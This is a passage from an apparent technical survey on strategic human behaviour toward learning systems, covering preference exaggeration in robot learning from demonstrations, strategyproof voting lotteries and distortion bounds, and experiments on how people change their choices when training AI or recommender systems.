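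This same property raises a doubt about the strategic path. Suppose the robot matched the average features of the two paths. Since each visit to a square is worth a fixed amount, a person's payoff from the robot would be half the value of their own path plus half the value, to them, of the other person's path. They control only their own path, and the honest one has the highest value by definition, so they could not gain by exaggerating. Li and colleagues prove that when payoffs are linear in the features, each person's own best action is a dominant strategy, for any number of people and any weights in the average.

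The quadratic program can nevertheless return a different path, because it minimises distance instead of maximising payoff. Suppose Alice values blue squares at 1, green ones at 0.9 and red ones at 0, while Bob values only red. Alice has two routes to the blue area. The direct one crosses red squares, and the detour mostly avoids them:

| | Blue | Red | Uncoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, direct route | 32 | 8 | 0 |
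| Alice, detour | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Bob | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Alice's honest choice is the direct route, worth 32. Her target is twice the direct route's features minus Bob's, or 64 blue and −24 red. The direct route misses this target by 32 in each colour, for a squared distance of 2,048. The detour misses by 34 and 26, for a squared distance of 1,832, so the program picks the detour. But a robot that matched the average would then visit 15 blue squares instead of 16. Alice would do worse on both her own path and the robot's in order to offset Bob's preference for red squares, which she doesn't mind.

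Distance is a good guide only when the robot can reach the target. If the features of the robot's path are close to those of a person's ideal path, its value to that person must be close to the best possible, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives a short proof. When the limits keep the robot from reaching the target, one path can be closer to it than another and still be worth less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that regret is the correct measure and that they used distance because regret takes a lot of computation.

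#### A robot that optimises

The robot in the experiment, however, infers the values of the features and then follows the single best path for them, with no noise, instead of matching the average. A slight change in the inferred values can therefore send it to a different part of the floor. Alice could gain a great deal if her detour made red look slightly less valuable than blue.

The difference is easiest to see when three people each pull one of three arms once and the robot treats each arm as a separate feature. A robot that matches features pulls each arm with the same frequency as the people did. This is equivalent to picking one person at random and copying their pull, so honesty is a dominant strategy. A robot that optimises the inferred reward always pulls the arm that got the most pulls from the people. This is plurality rule, and Asha can gain by switching to curry.

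The July paper's theorem that its method is not straightforward is therefore correct, at least for three people who care little about their own pulls. The gridworld result supports the theorem less directly. The solver found a path that differs from the honest one and depends on what the other person does, but the result does not show that this path earns the strategic person the highest payoff, or even a higher payoff than the honest path.

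### Whether computation is a barrier

Fickinger and colleagues set out to show that the difficulty of working out a useful lie, which some voting theorists had hoped would keep people honest, gives no protection here. In their December paper, they state as a proposition that a person can compute their best response in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate as the grid and the number of steps increase. Their solver took very little time on the 5 by 6 grid.

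The proof shows only that one can quickly find the probabilities whose expected features come closest to the target. Those probabilities may describe a mixture of paths, but a person who gives one demonstration has to pick one path. If the target is 20 blue squares and 20 red ones, tossing a coin between an all-blue path and an all-red path gives the right average, but either path alone is far from the target. Finding the single path whose total comes closest to a target can be much harder. Li and colleagues note that when people choose from a finite list of items, finding the best response involves a version of the subset-sum problem, in which one looks for numbers on a list that add up to a given total. No known method solves every large case of this problem quickly.

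The July paper more cautiously describes the same kind of solver as heuristic and its answers as approximate, which fits better. An approximate answer is enough in practice, because someone who wants to sway a robot needs only a path that works better than the honest one. Alice could find such a path by imagining the opposite of Bob's.

### Extreme messages to a chatbot

Fickinger and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as a real case of exaggeration. They point out that its users knew they were teaching it, and that pranksters influenced it through both the extreme racism of their messages and the number they sent. Both tactics can shift an average. Alice can move the robot from 0.4 to 0.5 without exaggerating if she steers honestly for three hours and Bob steers for one. She can spend at most all of each hour in the kitchen, whereas there is no obvious limit to how offensive a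 message can be. The pranksters also gave up nothing by sending their messages, so their own-choice weight was close to zero.

The Tay episode is weak evidence for the model. Fickinger and colleagues do not show that Tay averaged its inputs as their robot does. They also attribute part of the trouble to a conflict between a company that wanted a normal conversationalist and users who wanted to be entertained, and the gridworld leaves out that conflict.

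### Work on strategic demonstrators since 2025

Li and colleagues give the fullest recent theory of exaggeration, but it covers reported points rather than demonstrated paths. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 study problems similar to the gridworld one. Some have several demonstrators who don't act strategically, and others have strategic people who aren't jointly teaching an assistant that acts for all of them.

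*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) belongs to a line of work that treats differences between demonstrators as differences in skill. With six simulated demonstrators, its estimates of their expertise were off by less than 0.001 on average. Such estimates help a robot discount clumsy demonstrations, but they don't correct for Alice's, which are skilful but exaggerate her preference about the kitchen.

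*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulates several users with conflicting preferences who take turns correcting one robot. Some want it to pass through the lower of two gaps in a wall and others through the upper one. The users follow scripts and never exaggerate, but the results are relevant to whether an operator could detect and undo an exaggerated demonstration. When one of three users was clearly harmful, a method using a log of corrections and training updates identified the right person in 85 to 95% of runs. With six users whose preferences were drawn at random, using the log to rank them by influence worked no better than counting each user's corrections. Someone like Alice, whose demonstrations look like an ordinary strong preference, would presumably be hard to find.

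How well a known user's influence could be removed depended on how people corrected the robot. When people took full control, Pathak and Krishna could repeat the training without that user, keeping the other sessions in their original order, and get almost the same robot as if the user had never taken part. When people only nudged the robot, each recorded correction also contained part of the robot's own action, which the removed user had helped to shape. None of the methods tested fully removed that influence.

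*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who subsidises travellers for taking public transport and offers more to people who seem to need more persuading. A traveller who likes the bus could pretend to be a committed driver to get a better offer. In earlier models the traveller only has to report a false profile. Here the regulator infers the profile from repeated choices, so the traveller has to keep driving, and gives up both the bus and the subsidy on those days. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what the traveller can gain, which tightens as the profiles become harder to tell apart. A regulator who learns slowly may therefore face less manipulation, and their simulations with London travel data show the same effect. This is an example of the own-choice weight, but with one traveller at a time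 and no one like Bob to influence the regulator in the opposite direction.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines users who steer a recommendation algorithm over many steps and finds that they tend to emphasize what sets them apart from other kinds of users. Alice's extra time in the kitchen is similar, except that she is competing with Bob over one shared result. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), an assistant learns the rewards of others so that it can deal with them well later, and the strategic behaviour that matters comes after the learning, when the assistant interacts with them in the game.

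## An assistant that carries out each choice only once

People who always choose their favourites never reveal their second choices, which is why Ana and Ben miss out on curry. Fickinger and colleagues end both their 2020 papers with a mechanism meant to get people to reveal their whole rankings. The assistant carries out a person's choice of an arm only the first time they make it, so somebody who has already had noodles must name a different place to get lunch.

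### The mechanism step by step

With M arms, the mechanism lasts up to M rounds. Round number t goes like this:

1. Each person in turn names an arm.
2. If the person has not named that arm before, the assistant carries out the choice and awards the arm 1/t points. If they have, the person gets no payoff and the arm gets no points.
3. After everyone's turn, there is a small chance that the assistant stops and settles on an arm picked completely at random.

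If all M rounds pass without a stop, the assistant picks an arm at random, with each arm's chance proportional to its points.

In the December version, the chance of stopping after each round is 1 − 1/2^(1/M), where M is the number of arms. With three arms, this is about 21%. The chance of getting through all M rounds is exactly one half, however many arms there are. In the July version, Fickinger and colleagues give the chance of stopping as 1/2^(1/M), which is about 79% with three arms, so the assistant would reach the lottery less than 1% of the time. This is probably a slip, because the guarantee they state for the mechanism relies on a lottery half the time.

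If Ana and Ben name places in their true order, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Points | Ana names | Ben names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | noodles | salad |
| 2 | 1/2 | curry | curry |
| 3 | 1/3 | salad | noodles |

Noodles and salad get 4/3 points each and curry gets 1, so their chances in the lottery are 4/11, 4/11 and 3/11. The lottery gives Ana and Ben about 0.327 each, for a total welfare of 0.655. In half of cases the assistant stops early with a random arm, and including those cases brings average welfare to 0.661.

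That is better than the 0.6 they get from an assistant that counts only their honest favourites, but slightly worse than the 0.667 they would get if it always picked at random. The assistant now knows that both of them rank curry second, but second place is worth so much less than first that one first place and one last place together score more than two second places.

### Why the true order pays

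Someone who never repeats an arm eats at all three places if the rounds run to the end, so they can choose only the order. One reason to name better arms first is impatience, since Fickinger and colleagues assume that people value a payoff less the later it comes. Another is that the assistant may stop before the later lunches, so even a perfectly patient person should start with the best one. Ana's lunches are worth about 0.918 on average in her true order, and 0.876 if she has curry before noodles.

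Ana also does best under the lottery by giving her true order. If everyone names every arm, the total is always 11/3 points for two people and three arms. Swapping noodles and curry would then move 3/22 of the probability from noodles to curry, whatever Ben does, and Ana would lose about 0.027. The lottery works as if the assistant picked one of the two people at random, then picked that person's first, second or third choice with chances of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Ana's order matters only if the assistant picks her, and then she wants the arms she likes more to have higher chances. The lottery is therefore one of the strategyproof rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. As with the earlier voting rules, the argument assumes that Ben can't see Ana's choices and react to them.

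Ana's loss from giving a false ranking in the lottery doesn't depend on her lunches, so an assistant that can ask questions could ask for rankings and hold the lottery even when w is zero. That would spare everyone a meal at the place they like least.

### A gap in the printed algorithm

The argument for the lottery needs each person to hand out the same number of points, and the algorithm in the December paper does not ensure this. In round 3, Ana can name noodles again instead of salad. She then gets no lunch, but she loses nothing, because salad is worth 0 to her. Salad gets no points from her, and the total falls from 11/3 to 10/3:

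| | Noodles | Curry | Salad | Ana's expected payoff from the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana names salad | 4/11 | 3/11 | 4/11 | 0.327 |
| Ana repeats noodles | 4/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 0.360 |

This calculation uses the algorithm as printed and is not a result from either paper. It contradicts the July paper's claim that the algorithm gives people reason to share their true rankings.

In general, a person's payoff from the lottery rises when they withhold points from an arm worth less to them than they expect the lottery to bring, but they also give up a lunch unless the arm is worthless to them. Suppose Ines, who values noodles at 0.6, curry at 0.3 and salad at 0.1, takes Ana's place. Skipping salad raises her expected payoff from the lottery from 0.336 to 0.360. When she chooses, there is a 79% chance that the lottery will take place. She therefore skips salad if w is below about 0.19,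 and otherwise the lost lunch matters more.

Ben can skip noodles in the same way. If he and Ana both skip their last choice, each place gets one point and each of them expects 0.333, up from 0.327 when they both name everything. This trick helps them both here, unlike hiding their liking for curry, which left them both worse off.

A simple fix is to have the assistant assign the missing points itself. After the last round, it gives each person's unused points to the arms that person never named, split equally if there are several. Salad then gets its 1/3 from Ana whatever she does in round 3, so she gains nothing by repeating noodles. The assistant loses no information, since naming two of the three places already reveals which one she ranks last. It could also reject repeats until she names a new place, but she would then have to eat the salad.

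Rescaling everyone's points to the same total makes the problem worse. Ana's points for noodles and curry would count for more once she had skipped salad, and her expected payoff from the lottery would rise to 0.376. If she named only noodles, it would rise to 0.409.

### The guarantee and its proof

Fickinger and colleagues judge the mechanism by its welfare ratio, which voting theorists call "distortion". Because the assistant's final action is partly random, they use its average welfare to calculate the ratio. They state that the ratio grows no faster than √(M log M).

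The proof idea comes from Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*. They introduced harmonic scoring, which gives an option 1 point for each person who ranks it first, 1/2 for each who ranks it second, 1/3 for each who ranks it third, and so on. Their rule picks an option at random half the time and holds a lottery in proportion to points the other half. For N people whose payoffs each add up to 1, the argument runs as follows:

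1. An option that someone ranks k-th is worth at most 1/k to them, because the k − 1 options above it are worth at least as much. An option's welfare therefore never exceeds its points.
2. Together, the N people hand out at most N(ln M + 1) points.
3. Suppose the best option has at least N√((ln M + 1)/M) points. It then wins the lottery with a probability of at least 1/√(M(ln M + 1)). Since the lottery takes place half the time, average welfare is at least 1/(2√(M(ln M + 1))) of the best possible.
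4. Suppose the best option has fewer points than that. By step 1, its welfare is also below N√((ln M + 1)/M). The random pick has an average welfare of N/M, and it takes place half the time, so the ratio is again at most 2√(M(ln M + 1)).

With a hundred options, the bound on the mechanism's worst-case ratio is about 47. Picking at random has a worst-case ratio equal to the number of options, which here is 100. With three options, the bound is about 5, compared with 3 for a random pick. The bound is lower than the random pick's ratio only when there are at least fifteen options. The true worst-case ratio for three options may well be lower than 5, but it is at least 2.3, because the mechanism chooses noodles only 44% of the time even when everyone in an office values only noodles.

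Because of this gap, the printed algorithm fails to elicit true rankings, but the growth rate stated for it can still hold. If each person does as well as they can given what the others do, they leave out an arm only if it is worth no more to them than they expect from the lottery. An arm's welfare can therefore exceed its points by at most the lottery's average welfare. If that average is at least half of the best arm's welfare, the lottery already performs well. If not, the best arm's points are still at least half of its welfare, and steps 3 and 4 give a bound twice as large.

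### Rules that see only favourites

The mechanism compares well with rules that learn only people's favourites. These are the rates at which worst-case ratios grow with the number of options M, when there are many people:

| Rule | What people reveal | Strategyproof | Ratio grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular favourite wins | favourite | no | M² |
| Best rule without chance | ranking | no | M² |
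| One random person's favourite | favourite | yes | M^1.5 |
| Pick at random | nothing | yes | M |
| Harmonic rule | ranking | yes | √(M log M) |
| Best rule with chance | ranking | no | √M |

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) still gives M² as the best possible growth rate for rules that don't use chance, so learning whole rankings doesn't improve the rate unless the assistant also uses chance. Counting favourites is less risky in small groups, because the ratio grows like the number of people times M once there are more options than people.

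*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) gives the rate for choosing a random person's favourite. In the worst case, both this rule and counting favourites do worse than picking a place at random, because neither can pick a place that many people rank second and nobody ranks first.

### The best bounds now known

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, found the first rule with a ratio of order √M. Under this rule, an assistant choosing among a hundred lunch places first draws a representative shortlist of ten at random. Representative here means that, for any given place, on average less than a tenth of the group prefers it to everything on the shortlist. The assistant then picks a place at random, half the time from the shortlist and half the time from all hundred.

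The rule works because most people like some place on the shortlist at least as much as the group's best place. The rule's ratio is at most 2√M, or 20 for a hundred places. If the group is large enough, no rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a ratio below √M/2, or 5 for a hundred places.

In *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018) pointed out that the harmonic rule is strategyproof and proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings has a ratio of at least √(M ln M)/8. The harmonic rule, and with it the repaired mechanism of Fickinger and colleagues, therefore has the best growth rate of any strategyproof ranking rule.

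The proof also shows why the points fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3. A group within the office might all rank the same place r-th and like their top r places equally, while everyone else is indifferent. To protect such groups for every r at once, a rule must pick people's r-th choices with a chance roughly proportional to 1/r. The sum of these fractions grows like ln M, but the chances can't add up to more than 1, so each must shrink as M grows, which produces the extra factor in the bound.

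Asking people for numbers instead of rankings doesn't help much if honesty must be a dominant strategy. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), the best strategyproof rules that use chance are essentially those that use only rankings.

Numbers are far more useful if people answer honestly even without an incentive to. In another rule by Bhaskar and colleagues, the assistant draws a separate random number between 0 and 1 for each person and asks which places are worth at least that much to them. Someone who values curry at 0.4 says yes to it 40% of the time, so the assistant can estimate curry's welfare from the number of yeses. By their theorem, with three places and a million people, the chosen place's welfare is almost certainly within about 5% of the best. But Ana would have reason to say yes only to noodles.

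#### Small numbers of options

The growth rates of the two lower bounds are a poor guide to a choice among a few lunch places. The bound for strategyproof rules, √(M ln M)/8, exceeds the general one, √M/2, only when there are more than about nine million options. The two bounds therefore do not show that people lose anything by insisting on a strategyproof rule in a choice of ordinary size.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that, for two options, the best strategyproof rule has a ratio of exactly 1.5. It picks the more popular option with a probability that rises with its support, from 50% in a tie to 100% when everyone agrees. If two thirds of people prefer noodles to salad, it picks noodles about 62% of the time.

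*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compute exact worst-case ratios for the family of rules that includes the harmonic lottery, with up to five options. The ratios are much better than the general bounds suggest and lead to different recommendations about which rule to use.

The method relies on the fact that, for any set of rankings and any lottery, some worst case has each person liking their top few options equally and the rest not at all. For someone with Ana's ranking, this leaves only three sets of payoffs to check: (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). All other payoffs with that ranking are mixtures of these, and a mixture can't be worse than every set it combines.

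#### Other assumptions about payoffs

All these bounds require each person's payoffs to add up to 1. If each person's favourite is worth 1 instead, the rule with the shortlist still has a ratio of order √M, but no strategyproof rule can have a ratio that grows more slowly than M^(2/3). Ebadian and colleagues showed in 2022 that if payoffs can have any scale, no ranking rule has a ratio that grows more slowly than a random pick's, because one person might care more than everyone else combined.

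The results are much better when people's preferences reflect distances in a shared space, such as how far each person must walk to lunch. The ratio then compares the total distance under the rule with the smallest possible total. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) gives a rule with a ratio of at most 2.1248 for any number of options, and no rule can guarantee less than 2.11264. Neither figure grows with M because people who are close together in the space must have similar preferences.

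### Typical groups

A worst-case bound describes the group for which a rule does worst, even if that group is unusual. Protecting such a group can leave others worse off, as Ana and Ben's rankings show. Boutilier and colleagues showed how to compute the lottery with the best guarantee for any set of rankings, and Ebadian and colleagues found a faster method in 2026. For two people with opposite rankings of three places, the best lottery picks noodles and salad with probability 3/7 each and curry with probability 1/7. Its ratio is at most 1.75, compared with 1.96 for the repaired mechanism and 2 for a random pick.

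The lottery with the best guarantee protects pairs in which one person cares only about their favourite and the other is indifferent. Ana and Ben are not such a pair, and with their actual payoffs it gives them a welfare of 0.629, less than the 0.667 from a random pick.

Averages over many groups tell a similar story. For three people with payoffs drawn uniformly from the triangle, as before, these are the average levels of welfare from the assistant's action when everyone is honest:

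| Rule | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| Pick at random | 1.00 |
| Repaired mechanism | 1.05 |
| Most popular favourite wins | 1.37 |
| Best use of the three rankings | 1.40 |

The mechanism with by far the better worst-case growth rate does hardly better than a random pick here, and much worse than counting favourites. It collects everyone's full ranking but makes little use of it, because half the time it may ignore the rankings altogether, and the lottery often picks a place with few points.

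The last row of the table follows from another result by Boutilier and colleagues. If people's payoffs are independent draws from one distribution that treats all options alike, the best rule gives each rank its average payoff in points and picks the option with the most points. For payoffs drawn uniformly from the triangle, this is equivalent to giving three points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. If the payoff of each option is instead an independent draw between 0 and 1, the best rule is Borda.

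A rule doesn't need to use chance to do well on average. Any rule that uses chance is a mixture of rules that don't, and at least one of those must do as well on average as the mixture. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) proves this both for average welfare and for the average share of the best possible welfare. Boutilier and colleagues call their worst-case model "certainly the least practical" of the three they study.

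The average-case rules also have weaknesses, because a designer has to know which payoffs are common and people can exploit the rules. Suppose Asha ranks noodles, curry, salad; Bruno ranks curry, salad, noodles; and Chloe ranks salad, noodles, curry. Under the rule with three points for first place and one for second, all three places tie on four points. If Asha instead puts curry first and noodles second, curry wins with six points. Her payoff rises from an average of 1/3 to 0.4, the same gain she could make when the assistant counted only favourites.

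## Experiments with people who act to change what an algorithm learns

Asha, Ana and Ben always notice when a different choice would benefit them, and always make it. Real people may miss such chances, or have aims that a table of payoffs leaves out. Researchers have tested how people behave in bargaining games and with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see or hear on services such as TikTok and Spotify. People change their behaviour when they know an algorithm is learning from it, but often for reasons the bandit models don't include.

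### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analysed the choices of 213 people who played as responders. In each of 24 rounds, they were offered between $1 and $6 out of $10, by an AI in half the rounds and by another person in the other half. The researchers told 110 of them that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

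People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less (p = 0.01). The test statistic implies a modest gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. The groups did not clearly differ on offers of $4 or more. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI also made little difference, so the extra rejections don't look like hostility to machines.

Each rejection cost people very little. Treiman and colleagues paid a bonus of 5% of a person's earnings from one randomly chosen round. If every amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all offers of $3 or less lost 5 cents on average. The later session would pay 15%, so for someone sure to come back, the own-choice weight w was 5/15, or 1/3. They would recover the 5 cents if the offers they accepted in that session were 33 cents higher on average.

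This first experiment therefore fits the strategic account. Someone who expected the AI to learn which offers people accept could reject low offers now to get better ones later, just as Alice spends extra time in the kitchen to move the robot's average.

#### When only strangers will meet the AI

The second experiment removed this personal benefit for one group. Of 335 people, 127 expected to meet the AI they were training, 107 knew that only other people would meet it, and 101 heard nothing about training. If people cared only about their own payoffs, the second group would have no reason to reject anything that the third group accepts.

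Both training groups rejected more low offers than the third group, by about 0.6 standard deviations for people training the AI for themselves and 0.7 for people training it for others. Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two training groups, though a study of this size could have missed a gap of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. Both training groups also rejected more of the fair offers, probably mainly those of $4.

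Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want AI to be fair even when they won't benefit themselves. They also consider a more self-interested explanation, that people train an AI to treat strangers well because they expect strangers to do the same for them. A third possible explanation is the webcam picture, which only the training groups saw. People who feel watched may be less willing to accept a humiliating offer, regardless of what an AI learns from their choice.

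#### When fairness and profit conflict

In both experiments, someone who wanted better offers and someone who wanted a fairer AI would have acted the same way. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the roles in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* to separate these motives. They told some people that their answers would train an AI responder, and that they or others would later make offers to it. To earn the most, a person should accept every low offer, because this brings in money immediately and teaches the AI to accept low offers when it is that person's turn to propose.

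Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people train AI by intuition instead of working out what would benefit them. They could also have thought it through and decided that an AI shouldn't learn to accept unfair treatment. Either way, the participants were not doing what Asha does when she switches to curry.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, and offers further evidence against careful calculation. The researchers invited people to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before kept rejecting more offers. Someone acting strategically would have gone back to accepting them, since rejections no longer influenced any AI. Treiman and colleagues think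 the behaviour had become a habit.

Kool was similarly cautious in Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers had not asked people about their motives, and Kool said people "could just be taking the easy way out" by following a natural urge to reject unfair offers.

This persistence makes it harder to find out how people would choose if no assistant were learning from them. Telling Ines, Tom and Ruth that the lunch program had stopped recording their orders would not be enough. If they had spent two weeks ordering to influence what it learned, they might carry on out of habit.

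### False signals and wishes about the algorithm

A rejection made to train an AI is not an honest choice by the definition used for the lunch program, because the same person would have accepted the offer if nothing had been learning from it. But the person isn't necessarily misrepresenting a preference, which means trying to make an algorithm learn something untrue about what they value. They may be expressing a preference about the algorithm by truthfully showing how they want it to behave. Someone who rejects $2 gives the false impression that they would rather have nothing, but they may sincerely believe that an AI shouldn't offer people $2.

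If the AI's designers use these choices to predict which offers people accept, they will overestimate how often people refuse. But for learning which offers people consider fair, rejections by people who know they are training an AI may be better evidence than ordinary play.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people normally accept $2 out of $10 in 70% of cases and $4 in 90%. An AI that maximizes its own earnings should offer $2, which earns it an average of $5.60, compared with $5.40 for offering $4. Now suppose people accept $2 only half the time while they are training the AI. Low offers then earn it an average of just $4, so it learns to offer $4 instead. When people later go back to their normal behavior, the AI earns 20 cents less per round than it could have. The responders get an average of $3.60 instead of $1.40, and the two sides together get $9 instead of $7, because fewer offers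 are rejected. Distorted choices can therefore raise total welfare, as Asha's switch does when Bruno loves curry.

Higher stakes could help researchers distinguish the two motives. Since scaling all of a person's payoffs equally doesn't change their best choice in the bandit models, a strategic responder would reject the same offers if the bonuses were 50% and 150% instead of 5% and 15%. But someone who would pay a few cents to make an AI fairer might not pay a few dollars. Treiman and colleagues suggest varying the stakes, and note that in ordinary ultimatum games people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved. At each level of pay, the test would therefore have to compare people who are training an AI with people who aren't.

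### Listeners who adapt to a music player

Most people who use recommender systems know that their behaviour trains an algorithm. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether this knowledge changes how people behave. They built a music player that let people like, dislike, skip or restart songs, and analysed data from 657 people who each used it for two five-minute sessions.

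The player chose songs at random regardless of what the listener did, so differences between groups came from what people believed about the algorithm, not from the songs played. At the start, the researchers told half the people that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study would be used to learn what music the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers also told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest neither.

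These short messages had large effects. People who believed likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 6.4 for people who believed listening time mattered. The group given no information fell in between. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also spent about 18% less time on each song, which suggests that they gave up some listening to provide more feedback.

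People can adapt in this way without misleading the algorithm. Someone who rates twelve songs instead of six may give a true opinion of all twelve, and the algorithm then learns more. This would be closer to making one paperclip and one staple to teach a machine, as the person in the earlier example did, than to Ana hiding her liking for curry. If people who thought that listening time mattered were exaggerating, they would stay longer than they wanted on songs they liked and leave the others sooner, so their listening times would vary more. Cen and colleagues found more variation in that group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

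#### Strategy or helpfulness

If people acted only to improve their own recommendations, a hint about likes should have affected those who were going to receive recommendations the most. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that people brought habits and beliefs from services like Spotify into the experiment.

Cen and colleagues reject the idea that their results come mainly from people doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. People who were told that listening time mattered gave three fewer likes and dislikes than those who were told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes. People who expected recommendations also clicked more on controls that nobody had said the algorithm was tracking. This is good evidence against simple obedience, but people who wanted to help the researchers might still have chosen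 whichever kind of feedback seemed most useful to the algorithm.

Helpfulness doesn't as easily explain why people did more when they expected recommendations. The promise of recommendations also had a larger effect on people who used music services more than once a week, leading them to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. Frequent listeners probably care more about getting good recommendations, which would lower their own-choice weight. The models predict that people with a lower weight will give up more current enjoyment to influence the algorithm.

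The group that received no recommendations was in some ways more like the lunch office, because each person contributed to what was learned about everyone's tastes. They gave less feedback. However, they had nothing to gain from the result, whereas Ines, Tom and Ruth will have to eat whatever the program orders.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants said they tried to influence algorithms in everyday life. Some ignored things they liked because they didn't want to see too much of them later. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

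### Viewers who hide what they like

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, asked TikTok users about similar habits. Nearly 60% said they deliberately shaped their feeds. One user pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy, to steer the feed away from darker material. Another was very interested in religion but preferred to keep it out of the app because the app seemed too frivolous.

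The first user sent false signals about individual videos. The second hid a real interest to get a feed without religion. TikTok would have served this person worse if it had inferred their tastes perfectly and acted on them. These are self-reports, so they show that the idea is familiar, but not how often people act on it or whether it works.

Haupt and colleagues then modelled what happens when many people do this. In their model, the platform has the same goal as the user. It first commits to a rule that turns viewing records into recommendations. New users see a range of videos and decide how much of each kind to watch, knowing that this will affect what they get afterwards. The platform then recommends something to each of them. A user's total payoff is the sum of their enjoyment in the two phases, much like the combined payoff from one's own pulls and the assistant's action.

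They found that users exaggerate what sets them apart from other groups. People with minority tastes watch more of what their group likes, even when a video doesn't appeal to them, and may avoid popular videos they would enjoy.

Suppose one user in five is a birdwatcher and the rest are football fans. A new user sees one football video and one bird video. Birdwatchers watch the football video 60% of the time and the bird video 75% of the time, while football fans watch them 90% and 15% of the time. The platform assumes that people simply watch what they like, and afterwards recommends videos for whichever type is more probable. These are the probabilities it gives to a user being a birdwatcher:

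| What the user does | Probability of being a birdwatcher |
|---|---|
| Watches both videos | 45% |
| Watches only the bird video | 83% |

A birdwatcher who watches both the bird video and the football video will get football recommendations. If she skips the football video, she loses a few minutes of enjoyment but gets bird videos from then on. She hides her liking for football so that the platform learns her stronger interest in birds. She needs to do this only because the platform interprets her choices by comparing her with everyone else, so her behavior is consistent with the earlier conclusion that a lone person has no reason to mislead an assistant that serves them.

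A birdwatcher who skips football to get more bird videos can harm other birdwatchers. If birdwatchers usually skip football, the platform will learn to treat watching it as stronger evidence that someone is a football fan. Birdwatchers who just watch what they like, including football, are then less likely to get bird videos. Haupt and colleagues show more generally that strategic users can leave others in their own group worse off.

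#### Letting people watch without consequences

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the platform to tell people that it won't use popular videos to infer their tastes. If it ignores the football video in this example, a user who watches the bird video has a 56% chance of being a birdwatcher, whatever else she watches. She can therefore watch the football video and still get bird videos.

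Another remedy is to recommend minority content more often than the records alone would justify. If the platform acted as though 30% of users were birdwatchers, it would also recommend bird videos to people who watched both.

If users are honest, both remedies change the results for the same people. Of every thousand users, 90 birdwatchers who watched both videos would get what they want, and 108 football fans who watched both would get bird videos instead of football. The platform would therefore make slightly more mistakes than if everyone were honest and it used all the evidence. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much birdwatchers lose by having to hide their liking for football, and on how badly the platform served them before.

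The last remedy is to choose the first videos more carefully. A second bird video would help the platform identify birdwatchers but would bore most football fans. Haupt and colleagues therefore look for opening videos that people are likely to enjoy and that also reveal something about their tastes.

### Users who change each other's feeds

Most of these people wanted to improve their own feed. On many platforms, their choices also affect other people's feeds, because the platform uses what one person does to predict what similar people will like. Some users act on this to help others. On TikTok, for instance, readers have organised to interact more with books by marginalised authors, which they believed the algorithm recommended too rarely.

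Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, studied when such campaigns work. In their model, the platform has a table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. It can't learn every detail, so it breaks the table down into patterns of taste and keeps only those whose strength, or singular value, is above a threshold. It then gives each user the item rated highest in their row of the simplified table. When a group of people like only one item and nobody else likes it, the strength of their pattern is the square root of the sum of their squared ratings.

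Suppose a hundred people rate a popular novel 1 and a little-known novel 0, while nine people rate them the other way round. The strengths of the two patterns are √100, or 10, and √9, or 3. If the platform keeps only patterns stronger than 4, it discards the nine people's pattern and recommends the popular novel to everyone, which suits the hundred but gives the nine nothing they like. Fedorova and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the cut-off lies between the strengths of the minority's patterns and those of the majority's.

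Now suppose fifty of the hundred rate the little-known novel 0.8, although they have no interest in it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 4.6, and the platform keeps it. The fifty still get the popular novel, because they rate it higher. The nine now get the novel they like, and total welfare rises from 100 to 109.

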